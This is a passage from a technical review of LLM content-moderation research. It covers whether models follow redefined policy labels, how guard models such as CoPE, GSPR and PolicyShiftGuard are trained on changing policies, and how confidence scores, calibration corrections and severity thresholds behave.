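Mohammadi and colleagues treat a drop in score as a sign that a model used the definitions, which implies that they scored all answers against the original labels. In that case, GPT-4's average would have fallen slightly below zero if it had followed the wrong pairings as accurately as the correct one. Its average was 0.27, so it must often have kept the original meanings. They write in one place that models generally prioritise the definitions in the prompt, but the figures better fit the conclusion in their abstract that models often fall back on their internal representations.

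Small differences in these scores mean little, because GPT-4 scored 0.36, 0.42 and 0.44 with correct definitions in three of the paper's experiments. Mistral-7B's result is uninformative because the model scored near chance even with the correct pairing.

Casanova and colleagues used milder conflicting definitions, each a plausible one from another toxicity dataset. Narrow definitions still left the models' flag rate 7 to 12 percentage points too low, and broad ones left it 9 to 13 points too high. It's hard to tell whether the models applied the borrowed definitions correctly, because nobody relabelled the posts to match them.

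Accuracy was a poor indicator of whether the models had the right definition. Average accuracy was 82.6% with one borrowed definition of hate speech and 82.0% with the datasets' own definitions. The models' stated confidence was also a poor indicator, averaging 87.0% without a definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the borrowed ones.

Casanova and colleagues also found that definitions, examples and automatically optimised prompts corrected 34.8% of the answers that models had got wrong without them, and 20.8% of the wrong answers given with more than 90% confidence. Some of these answers may have been marked wrong because of errors in the reference labels, and a better prompt should not change those. Still, the low figures suggest that a model's initial classification of a post is hard to change by prompting.

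### Whether swapped labels are a fair test

A low score on swapped labels doesn't show that a model would fail to apply a reasonable definition. Arguably, no sensible policy would use the name "terrorism" for riots. A person who received such a codebook would suspect a mistake, and a model that keeps to the ordinary meaning may be doing what its user wants. In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 declined to answer when the definitions for a logic task contradicted the label names.

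But platforms do change policies without renaming them. A platform may narrow "harassment" to repeated conduct, or extend "hate" to cover caste, and keep the old names because its reports, appeals forms and software all use them. The model then has to prioritize the new definition over the name's earlier meaning.

Such changes move a category's boundary, whereas the swap tests exchange whole categories. Mishra and colleagues state that their test doesn't measure whether a model can learn new boundaries. The elephant rule and the borrowed toxicity definitions come closer to testing this, but the results differ. Small models did poorly on the elephant rule, while Casanova and colleagues' models adjusted to narrower and broader definitions. Swap tests are best treated as stress tests that show a model's reliance on names and examples. They can't predict how often it will misapply a modest revision.

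The evidence also comes mainly from political text and older open models. Mishra and colleagues tested no model larger than Llama-3.3-70B, and He and colleagues tested none above 9 billion parameters. The moderation results come from GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and open models of similar age. Nobody appears to have published the same tests for current models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or for policy-adaptive guard models, which may follow definitions much better.

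### Redefining harassment with old examples in the prompt

Suppose a forum has treated any insult aimed at a named user as harassment, along with calls for others to pester someone. It now rewrites the definition to allow a single insult but count repeated unwanted messages as harassment, even if they are polite. The forum leaves two old examples in the prompt: "Dana, you are worthless", labelled harassment, and "Fifth message today, Dana. I'll keep writing until you answer", labelled allowed.

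A hypothetical test set of 1,000 posts contains 60 single insults, 20 calls to pester someone, 20 cases of repeated messages and 900 posts that are harmless under either definition. The old and new definitions disagree only about the single insults and the repeated messages, which make up 80 posts. The first row of the table follows from the definitions, and the other figures are invented.

| How the posts are labelled | Single insults flagged (of 60) | Calls to pester flagged (of 20) | Repeated messages flagged (of 20) | Accuracy | New definition followed on the 80 disputed posts |
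|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition applied perfectly | 60 | 20 | 0 | 92.0% | 0% |
| New definition, old examples | 42 | 19 | 6 | 94.3% | 30% |
| New definition, no examples | 24 | 18 | 12 | 96.6% | 60% |
| New definition, relabelled examples | 9 | 19 | 16 | 98.6% | 84% |

A model unaffected by the change would still score 92%, so the forum should report results for the disputed posts separately. It could also keep those posts for regular audits of its label system.

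The order of the last three rows follows Llama-3.3-70B's results on protests and violence, where outdated examples were worse than none and relabelled ones were best. If the forum can't relabel its examples on the day the policy changes, it should consider removing the affected ones until it can.

Relabelling is harder when a definition gets broader than when it gets narrower. The forum can find the single insults that are now allowed by rereading only the posts it labelled as harassment. But it has to search all the posts it left alone for the repeated messages that now count, and each may look harmless without the others. If the forum retrieves examples from thousands of past decisions, any it misses can still end up in a prompt with their old labels.

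The forum could also rename the category, perhaps to "repeated or organised harassment", so that the name fits the new definition. A neutral code such as "H2" would avoid misleading associations but also lose helpful ones. There are no published results for either option in moderation.

If a definition of harassment allows single insults but an example below it labels "Dana, you are worthless" as harassment, a new human moderator would probably ask which is right. Halterman and Keith (2026) warn in *What is a protest anyway?* that a language model can silently accept an unclear category where human annotators would ask questions. The forum therefore has to check for such contradictions itself before it uses the new policy.

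## Training models to apply policies they have not seen

The first Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, took its list of harm categories from the prompt. An operator could replace Meta's taxonomy with another, either zero-shot or with a few labelled examples to help the model adjust. But a model doesn't necessarily use the taxonomy it is given. For example, the later Llama Guard 3 kept replying in its own format when Li and colleagues supplied other categories.

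### Why one taxonomy isn't enough

A model trained on a single policy can learn to label posts correctly without using the policy text. This may be why fine-tuning didn't make Mishra and colleagues' models follow rearranged definitions.

A model trained on several taxonomies can still learn a single label for each kind of text if each text appears under only one taxonomy. The table shows four posts under three hypothetical hate speech policies.

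| Post | Narrow: threats only | Middle: threats and insults | Broad: also stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone should smash the immigrants' windows." | Violates | Violates | Violates |
| "Immigrants are stupid." | Allowed | Violates | Violates |
| "You speak so well for an immigrant." | Allowed | Allowed | Violates |
| "Immigrants queued outside the consulate." | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

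A model that had memorised the middle policy and ignored the prompt would be right in 10 of the 12 cases, or 83%. Its two errors would be on the second and third posts, the only ones whose labels change with the policy. Training data and tests both need plenty of such posts, because a model that ignores the policy cannot label them correctly every time.

### Contradictory example training

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a model trained on many posts of this kind. CoPE has 9 billion parameters and is based on Google's Gemma 2. It answers 1 if a text meets the criteria in the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The team, led by the company Zentropi, calls its method contradictory example training because the same text takes opposite labels under different policies. It has four steps:

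1. For each of seven harm areas, the team wrote a moderately strict "seed" policy with a definition, a list of violations, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.
2. They wrote four more versions, from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing violations and exceptions. Each version also used different wording.
3. In some areas, they made three to five small edits to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. They left the rest of the wording alone, so the model had to notice the edit.
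4. They labelled the same texts under every version and trained the model on the resulting sets of policy, text and label.

An area could have 15 to 25 policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that a model trained on both extremes can apply any policy between them. This is a narrower skill than applying a policy on a new subject. They left out rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, so the method hasn't been shown to work for a policy on misinformation.

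### Labelling with two versions of a policy

Contradictory labels are useful only if each one follows from its policy. If a policy is vague, a model can do well by guessing what most people would find offensive. The team therefore developed binocular labelling, which finds a policy's ambiguities by checking where two wordings of it lead to different labels.

A person drafts the policy, and Claude 3 Opus rewords it without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool powered by GPT-4, then labels a collection of texts under each wording. People review only the texts that received different labels, choose the label that is more faithful to the original draft, and revise the draft to remove the ambiguity. They repeat this until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9, then correct the remaining disagreements by hand.

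Reviewing only the posts on which two wordings disagree saves a lot of reading. If each wording flags 1,000 of 10,000 posts and 900 of those posts are the same, the F1 between the wordings is 0.9, and people have to review only 200 posts.

The weakness is that GPT-4 produces both sets of labels. If it makes the same mistake with both wordings, the labels match and nobody checks them. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that independent human readers apply in the same way, but the 0.9 in this procedure measures agreement between two runs of GPT-4.

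### Results in seven harm areas

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on texts and policy versions they had kept out of training. Its F1 was 91% on hate speech, 90% on toxicity, 89% on sexual content, 88% on self-harm and 73% on harassment. GPT-4o matched it on self-harm and scored lower on the other four. On harassment, GPT-4o caught only 17% of violations, for an F1 of 30%. The paper gives no scores for the other two areas, violent threats and drug sales.

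On Ethos, a public hate speech dataset, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84%. Two guard models with fixed taxonomies, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, scored 83% and 82%, so a high score on Ethos is weak evidence that a model can read a policy. The paper doesn't compare CoPE with the original Gemma 2 or with a version trained without contradictions, so the effect of the method is unknown.

Zentropi released a successor, CoPE-B, in May 2026. Its documentation, *CoPE-B-A4B*, gives F1 scores, measured by Zentropi, for all seven areas. It also includes scores for Gemma 4, the model that CoPE-B started from. The test policies were new to CoPE-B, but they cover the same subjects as its training policies.

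| Harm area | CoPE | CoPE-B | Gemma 4 before training | GPT-5.4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Harassment | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Hate speech | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Sexual content | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
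| Violence | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Training raised Gemma 4's average by five points, with the largest gains on toxicity and violence, but lowered its scores on drugs and sexual content. CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4 depends on toxicity, and without that area both would average 0.81. The CoPE team defines toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. GPT-5.4 caught every violation of this policy, but only 41% of its flags were correct. It may have used the broader, ordinary meaning of "toxic", which is the kind of error contradictory training is meant to prevent. CoPE-B had the advantage of training on other versions of the same unusual policy.

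The test sets are probably small. The published recall figures are consistent with about 30 violations for drugs, 33 for toxicity and 39 for violence, so missing one more violation would lower recall by around three points.

CoPE-B's precision on sexual content was 0.69, down from its predecessor's 0.98. Zentropi says operators can fix this by using a policy that better matches their own labelled data, and advises them to revise policies written for the older model. A policy that works well with one version of a model may need rewriting for the next. Zentropi also said it would publish a separate test of how well the model follows different policies on the same content.

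Outside evidence is less favourable. When Paschalides and colleagues added definitions to CoPE's prompt, it lost accuracy on three of four hate speech datasets.

### Rewarding correct verdicts and categories

Other developers have used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 10,000 public examples, with the same 18 categories in every prompt. The model had to reason about the categories before answering. It earned one reward for using the required format and another for the correct safe/unsafe verdict.

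To test RSafe on an unfamiliar taxonomy, Zheng and colleagues used WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that they had kept out of training. F1 was 0.772 with RSafe's usual categories and 0.823 with the test set's own, while accuracy rose less, from 82.8% to 84.5%. These figures imply that for every 1,000 prompts, the new categories led RSafe to catch about 70 more harmful ones but also to wrongly flag about 50 more harmless ones. RSafe therefore responded to the new taxonomy despite having trained on only one, though much of its response was to flag more prompts overall.

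GSPR, the guard model that Li and colleagues developed, trains on 19 taxonomies containing 167 policies. Each prompt includes a sample of the categories from one taxonomy, always with the correct one among them. The model first learns from 1,383 explanations that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote after seeing the right answers. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

*R* = *R*_format × (α₁ *R*_verdict + α₂ *R*_category), where α₁ + α₂ = 1

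The verdict and category each score 1 if correct and 0 if not. The format scores 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if the answer is too long and 0 if it breaks the rules. Training compares each answer's reward with the average for the same item. Suppose four well-formatted answers about an unsafe post earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for verdict and category, weighted equally. The average is 0.5, so training strengthens the fully correct answer, weakens the fully wrong one and leaves alone the two that got only the verdict right.

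The next table shows how often models named the right category on four datasets whose taxonomies GSPR hadn't been trained on. Li and colleagues ran all the tests, and they used RSafe's method to train a model on their own data.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 76.5% |
| RSafe's method, with a fixed list of categories | 25.2% | 18.5% |
| Varied lists, with no reward for the category | 74.1% | 72.2% |
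| GSPR | 79.7% | 79.9% |

Training with a fixed list of categories removed much of the models' ability to name categories from a new list. Some of the loss may come from the answer format, because RSafe's method requires only a safe/unsafe verdict. Varying the lists restored most of the ability, even without a category reward. For Qwen3-8B, though, the whole GSPR procedure improved category naming by only about three points over the untrained model. Its safe/unsafe accuracy barely changed, from 92.7% to 93.1%. Developers who start from a stronger model may gain less.

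### Rationales and varied taxonomies at Roblox

Nandwana and colleagues trained Roblox Guard 1.0 on about 384,000 examples. They used three public datasets, keeping each one's original taxonomy, and added examples that language models generated from Roblox's own policy. Many examples include a rationale written by DeepSeek-R1. The team varied the order of the rationale, label and category so that the model wouldn't depend on one format.

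The RobloxGuard paper describes its model as generalising to unseen taxonomies and reports an F1 of 79.6% on RobloxGuard-Eval. But that benchmark uses the Roblox taxonomy, which also shaped the generated training data. A version trained only on the three public datasets is a better test of an unfamiliar taxonomy, and it scored 20.3%. GPT-4o scored 66.3% with no special training, so training on three other taxonomies evidently didn't teach the model to apply this one.

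Roblox Guard had mixed results on datasets it had not trained on. It had the best F1 of the seven models tested on ToxicChat (79.1%) and SafeRLHF (69.9%), but scored 70.3% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, compared with ShieldGemma's 82.1%. Including rationales in the training data had no consistent effect. Leaving them out lowered F1 by 3.9 points on HarmBench and 3.3 on OpenAI's dataset, but raised it by about a point on SafeRLHF and XSTest.

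### Editing the rules and relabelling the content

*SingGuard* (June 2026) varies both the policy in the prompt and the labels on the content. Its developers show the model the full policy, a subset, a single rule, or several rules merged and reworded. They also widen or narrow rules, add exemptions and change which rule takes priority, then relabel the same content to match. A new exemption can change an item's label from unsafe to safe, and a wider rule can do the reverse. Language models propose and check many of these edits.

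The accompanying benchmark has 2,000 items for testing changed rules, 500 for each of four cases:

| Label under the original policy | Label under the new policy | What the new policy contains |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The old matching rule is gone, but a new one applies |
| Unsafe | Safe | The old matching rule is gone, and nothing else applies |
| Safe | Unsafe | A new rule applies |
| Safe | Safe | No rule applies |

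Every policy also contains rules that don't apply to the item, so a model can't succeed by flagging content whenever a policy has a new rule. A model that always kept the original label would score 50%.

In the developers' tests with changing rules, SingGuard averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. This is a clear improvement, but SingGuard still makes many errors. On a set balanced like the one above, a model that got every unchanged label right could reach 74% with fewer than half of the changed labels right.

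### OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which each prompt contained several policies. A model got credit for an item only if it answered correctly under every policy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
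| gpt-oss-120b (the larger model's base) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (the smaller model's base) | 32.1% |

As with SafePyramid's exact-match scores, accuracy on each policy will be higher than accuracy on all the policies in a prompt at once. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies in each prompt, but if there were five and errors were independent, the larger model would be right about 86% of the time on each policy and its base model about 80%.

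Training helped much less on public datasets with a single set of instructions. F1 rose from 80.4% to 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and from 76.7% to 79.3% on ToxicChat, where gpt-5-thinking scored 81.0%. In Zentropi's tests, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 0.75, compared with 0.72 for its base model. The training seems to help most when a model has to distinguish between several policies, although SafePyramid shows that it still fails on long policies with exceptions.

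These scores may not reflect performance on unseen policies. OpenAI used its own internal policies for the multi-policy test and doesn't state whether it had trained the models on them.

OpenAI suggests that training a dedicated classifier on tens of thousands of high-quality labels may still be worthwhile for more complex risks. This makes the most sense when the rules are stable.

### Images under changing policies

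Some of the most direct tests of whether a model follows a change of policy use images. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built a benchmark of 2,000 items from only 265 images, so that most images appear under several policies and take different labels. There are 28 policies covering seven kinds of risk. Three of the privacy policies work like this:

| Image | Social media sharing | Street view | Identity check |
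|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Car with a legible number plate | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Passport | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The identity check accepts only images of identity documents and bank cards, which are usually considered private. Each prompt contains one policy for each of the seven risks, and an image is unsafe if any policy blocks it.

Song and colleagues used three models and a program to label each combination of image and policy, instead of having people label every one. The models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a recognisable face, and the program applied each policy's rule to the majority answers. Human checkers agreed with the resulting labels on 88% to 90% of items, so a model that scored much higher might be matching mistakes in the labels.

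The main metric is the Policy Shift Score (PSS). For each image and type of risk, it takes every pair of policies that give the image different labels, and counts a pair as correct only if the model is right under both:

PSS = average over images and risks of (correct pairs / all pairs with different labels)

The selfie has two such pairs: social media with street view, and social media with the identity check. A model that blocks the selfie under all three policies gets two of the three decisions right, but its PSS is 0. A model that is right about social media and street view but wrongly allows the selfie in the identity check also gets two right, and its PSS is 50%. Any model that ignores the policy scores 0, while random guessing would score about 25%. A score below 25% suggests that a model tends to give the same answer regardless of the policy.

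Half of the benchmark has policies from the family used to train PolicyShiftGuard, the team's own model, and the other half has policies held out of training. The table gives results for both halves.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar policies | PSS, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | F1, held-out policies | PSS, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 73.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
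| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 45.4% | 78.3% | 74.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 42.7% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 48.4% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.1% | 4.2% | 52.3% | 54.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 2.0% | 50.7% | 9.9% | 1.1% |

F1 alone is misleading. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model that reasons about images, has an F1 of 54.7% on held-out policies, close to GPT-5.4's, but it almost never changes its answer correctly when the policy changes.

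Song and colleagues report that their model, PolicyShiftGuard, has the best average F1, at 76.9%, but that average includes the familiar policies. On the held-out policies, its accuracy was 16 points lower, and Gemini beat it on both accuracy and F1. PolicyShiftGuard kept its lead only on PSS, which covers less of the test. For example, the identity check is the only held-out policy that concerns privacy, so an image's privacy label can't change within the held-out half. The privacy items in that half should therefore count towards accuracy but not PSS. They are also hard. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that PolicyShiftGuard-7B started from, got 4.7% of them right.

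The same paper tests whether contradictory examples are enough by themselves. In the second stage of training, PolicyShiftGuard sees the same image under a policy that blocks it and one that allows it. Besides rewarding correct answers, training penalises the model unless its score for "unsafe" is higher under the blocking policy by a set margin *m*:

penalty = max(0, *m* − [*s*(unsafe | blocking policy) − *s*(unsafe | allowing policy)])

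With this penalty, the 7B model's average F1 rose from 72.9% after the first stage to 76.9% after the second. Without it, second-stage training on the same contradictory pairs lowered F1 to 59.2%. CoPE's developers report good results without describing any such penalty, so this finding may not carry over to text or to larger training sets.

Reasoning before answering improved the score of an untrained model but lowered that of a trained one. It raised untrained Qwen3.5-35B's average PSS from 18.6% to 29.8%, but increased the time per image from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. When Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard-7B to reason first, its average F1 was 64.6%, 12 points lower than with short answers.

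Their model also scored a macro-F1 of 61.7% on SafeEditBench, an earlier image benchmark with five policies. SafeGuard-VL, which comes from the same paper as SafeEditBench, scored 45.6% in their test, below the 48.7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training.

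## Label bias, confidence scores and thresholds

Most models can attach a score to a label, and an operator sets the threshold score for flagging a post. By moving this threshold, the operator can make moderation stricter or more lenient without changing the policy or the model. This works well only if the scores are reliable. Label bias, a model's tendency to prefer one label whatever the content, can shift all the scores in one direction, and overconfidence gives doubtful posts scores similar to those of clear ones.

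### Turning a label into a score

Before a model writes "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a number called a logit for each word it could write next. The logits *z* of the two labels give a probability:

p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

Logits of 3 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe" give "unsafe" a probability of 0.73 under a softmax over the two labels. This calculation excludes every other word the model might have written.

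Some providers don't expose token probabilities. An operator can then ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree, so that four "unsafe" replies out of five give a score of 0.8. Hu compared all three methods on six general-purpose models. Confidence stated on a scale of 1 to 10 was closer to the models' real accuracy than token probability was. But token probability was better than both stated confidence and agreement across five answers at separating right answers from wrong ones, which matters more for deciding what people should review.

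### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into *M* bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|, for *m* = 1, …, *M*

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, acc(B_m) is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. Suppose a model's answers fall into two bins. One has 600 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 85% of them are right. The other has 400 answers with an average confidence of 70%, and 65% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 8%.

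On a test set that is half harmful, a model that flagged everything with 50% confidence would have an ECE of zero. A single ECE for the whole test set can also hide a large difference between classes. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged most of the harmless items in Hu's tests, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones.

### Contextual calibration

Label bias can come from the label names. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 equal numbers of texts on each of 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to favour names that are common on the web. The position of an answer can also matter. When Hu swapped the answer letters, the more common type of error changed in four of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

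Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The operator replaces the post in the prompt with an empty string or a filler such as "N/A" and records the probability of each label. For a real post, the operator then divides each label's probability by the recorded one and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
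| Post | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Post divided by empty input | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The decision changes from unsafe to safe. With two labels, the correction is equivalent to setting the threshold at 0.70, the score of the empty input, so a post counts as unsafe only if its original score is above that. Despite its name, the method isn't designed to make confidence match accuracy.

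Contextual calibration assumes that an empty input should score 50–50. That is reasonable for film reviews, but in moderation an empty message is harmless, and a good model should classify it as safe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested guard models on a single space. WildGuard gave the space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration would lower its threshold for "unsafe" to 0.5%. The correction makes more sense for Aegis-Guard-Defensive, which gave the space only a 29.4% probability of being safe.

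Contextual calibration had mixed effects. On users' messages, it lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) for five of six guard models, by less than three percentage points each, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On chatbots' replies, it raised ECE for seven of nine models, including MD-Judge, whose ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

Replies may be harder to calibrate because the model classifies them together with the user's message, so there is no obvious empty input. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 gave a blank reply a 62.9% chance of being safe after a safe message and 16.4% after an unsafe one. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a related problem in tasks that compare two texts. If both texts are "N/A", the model may treat them as a match, so the filler itself introduces a bias.

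### When every tweet gets the same label

Gundem and colleagues tested contextual calibration on TweetEval-Hate, a set of tweets labelled "hate" or "non-hate". With eight examples in the prompt, calibration lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy on 256 tweets from 61.33% to 38.67%. The result was identical in all five runs and with 16 examples.

Qwen2's accuracies before and after the correction add up to 100%, which suggests that every answer flipped. The macro-F1 scores confirm that it gave all 256 tweets one label before the correction and the other label afterwards, so it wasn't detecting hate in either case. Giving every tweet the more common label would get 157 right and produce a macro-F1 of 38.01, which is Qwen2's score before the correction. Giving them all the other label would get 99 right and produce a macro-F1 of 27.89, its score afterwards.

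The correction also ruined a model that had been working. The table gives macro-F1 with eight examples, including results for two other corrections.

| Model | No correction | Contextual | Batch | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 38.01 | 27.89 | 38.01 | 53.63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 39.86 | 27.89 | 53.59 | 48.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.55 | 27.89 | 63.25 | 67.53 |

With contextual calibration and 4, 8 or 16 examples, all three models gave every tweet the same label. The models probably rated the empty input as almost certainly "non-hate", so dividing by that score pushed every tweet towards "hate".

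### Newer corrections

Batch calibration replaces the empty input with the average probabilities for a batch of real posts. With two labels, this sets the threshold at the average "unsafe" score, which is sensible when the labels are about equally common. On a forum where 2.7% of posts are unsafe, the average score might be 5%, and the model would flag every post that scores above that. Liu and colleagues saw the reverse problem on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful and batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%.

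Contextual and batch calibration can only shift a model's scores. The supervised calibration that Gundem and colleagues propose can also stretch or reverse them:

corrected log-odds = *w* × original log-odds + *b*

The log-odds are the logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's. To estimate *w* and *b*, the software leaves some of the labelled examples out of the prompt and has the model classify them using the rest. A negative *w* helps when the model tends to score the wrong label higher. Across nine datasets and three models, the method raised macro-F1 by an average of 11.1 points compared with no correction. It was slower than the simpler corrections, taking between 43 and 260 seconds to classify 256 texts with eight examples, compared with about 11 seconds.

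A bias correction measured once becomes inaccurate if the prompt contains different retrieved examples for each post. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the bias from the examples in the prompt. The method measures each example's "surprise", which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the label before processing it. A small network learns from labelled data how these surprises shift the model's next answer. Average accuracy over eight datasets rose by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.5 for Qwen2.5-7B.

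On the YouTube comment spam dataset, the closest to moderation, surprise calibration raised the 7B model's accuracy from 87.5% to 90.6%. Contextual calibration, recalculated for each comment, lowered it to 84.2%. Neither team tested its new method on a model with more than 13 billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to current large models.

### How far to trust a moderator's confidence

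Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error was 14.4% for users' messages and 11.4% for chatbots' replies. Several models, including Llama Guard 3, gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence.

WildGuard accurately classified messages written to get around a chatbot's safety rules, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its confidence scores were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 34.9%. The guard models' calibration on chatbot replies depended on which chatbot wrote the reply. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on replies from Qwen and 37.3% on replies from Koala. A threshold tuned for one chatbot may therefore need checking when the operator switches to another.

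Hu's Safety-Flag tests general-purpose and guard models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks. Roughly half of the items are harmful, and the paper converts every label to "flag" or "do not flag". As a check, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 items and agreed closely with the converted labels (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87). The main comparison covers six general-purpose models and four guard models, all open and none recent.

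The general-purpose models' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12.6% to 36.8%. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number *T*, removed most of this error. The best *T* was 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A raw confidence of 99% becomes about 85% for OLMo and 62% for Llama, so the same threshold on raw scores corresponds to quite different calibrated confidences for the two models.

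Liu and colleagues got much less from temperature scaling. It lowered average ECE on replies for eight of nine models, but by at most about three points. They fitted *T* on one benchmark and applied it to the others, whereas Hu fitted it on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half. An operator should fit *T* on labelled posts from its own platform.

Temperature scaling doesn't change how a model's answers rank by confidence, and this ranking determines how much human review helps. Hu measured how far each model's error rate would fall if people handled the half of the items on which it was least confident. The rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. OLMo's error rate on the other half was still 24.7%, so such a review would miss many mistakes that OLMo made with confidence.

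All four guard models wrongly flagged fewer harmless items than the average general-purpose model, and they were better calibrated. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's built-in policy covers only four types of harm, and adjusting the threshold can't make up for categories that a model wasn't trained to detect.

### Labels with degrees of severity

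A model's labels can also indicate severity. Qwen3Guard, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), answers "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". "Controversial" is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or the application. Operators can treat this label as unsafe if they want strict moderation, or as safe if they want lenient moderation. Because the model also names a category, an app for teenagers could block "controversial" sexual content while allowing "controversial" political content.

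The Qwen Team trained two models on different mixes of safe and unsafe samples, so that one flagged content readily and the other sparingly. The team then labeled training items "controversial" where the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks what was borderline for those models, which may differ from what is borderline under a particular forum's rules.

The choice of mode has a large effect on measured performance. The table gives F1 scores for the 8B model on users' messages.

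| Benchmark | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

The report's headline average of 90.0, which also covers two easier benchmarks, uses the better mode for each benchmark. With either mode alone, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard model. The design is meant to let operators pick a mode for each policy, but they need labelled posts to know which mode suits a policy.

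Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained FlexGuard, an 8B model that gives each text a category and a risk score from 0 to 100. The scale has five severity tiers, from benign to extreme, each 20 points wide. By default, a strict platform flags everything from 20 up, a moderate one from 40 and a loose one from 60. An operator with labelled posts can instead choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on those posts.

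A language model assigned the training scores using a written scale. Ding and colleagues then rescaled them to match the datasets' existing labels, placing safe items between 0 and 40 and unsafe ones between 40 and 100. A raw score of 50 became 20 if the item was labeled safe and 70 if it was labeled unsafe.

The paper's benchmark, FlexBench, scores the same items at all three strictness levels. The table gives F1 on 2,000 user messages. The last row isn't in the paper but follows from the share of items that count as unsafe at each level (50%, 37.5% and 25%).

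| Model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, default thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, tuned thresholds | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5, given the rules for each level | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, tuned thresholds | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

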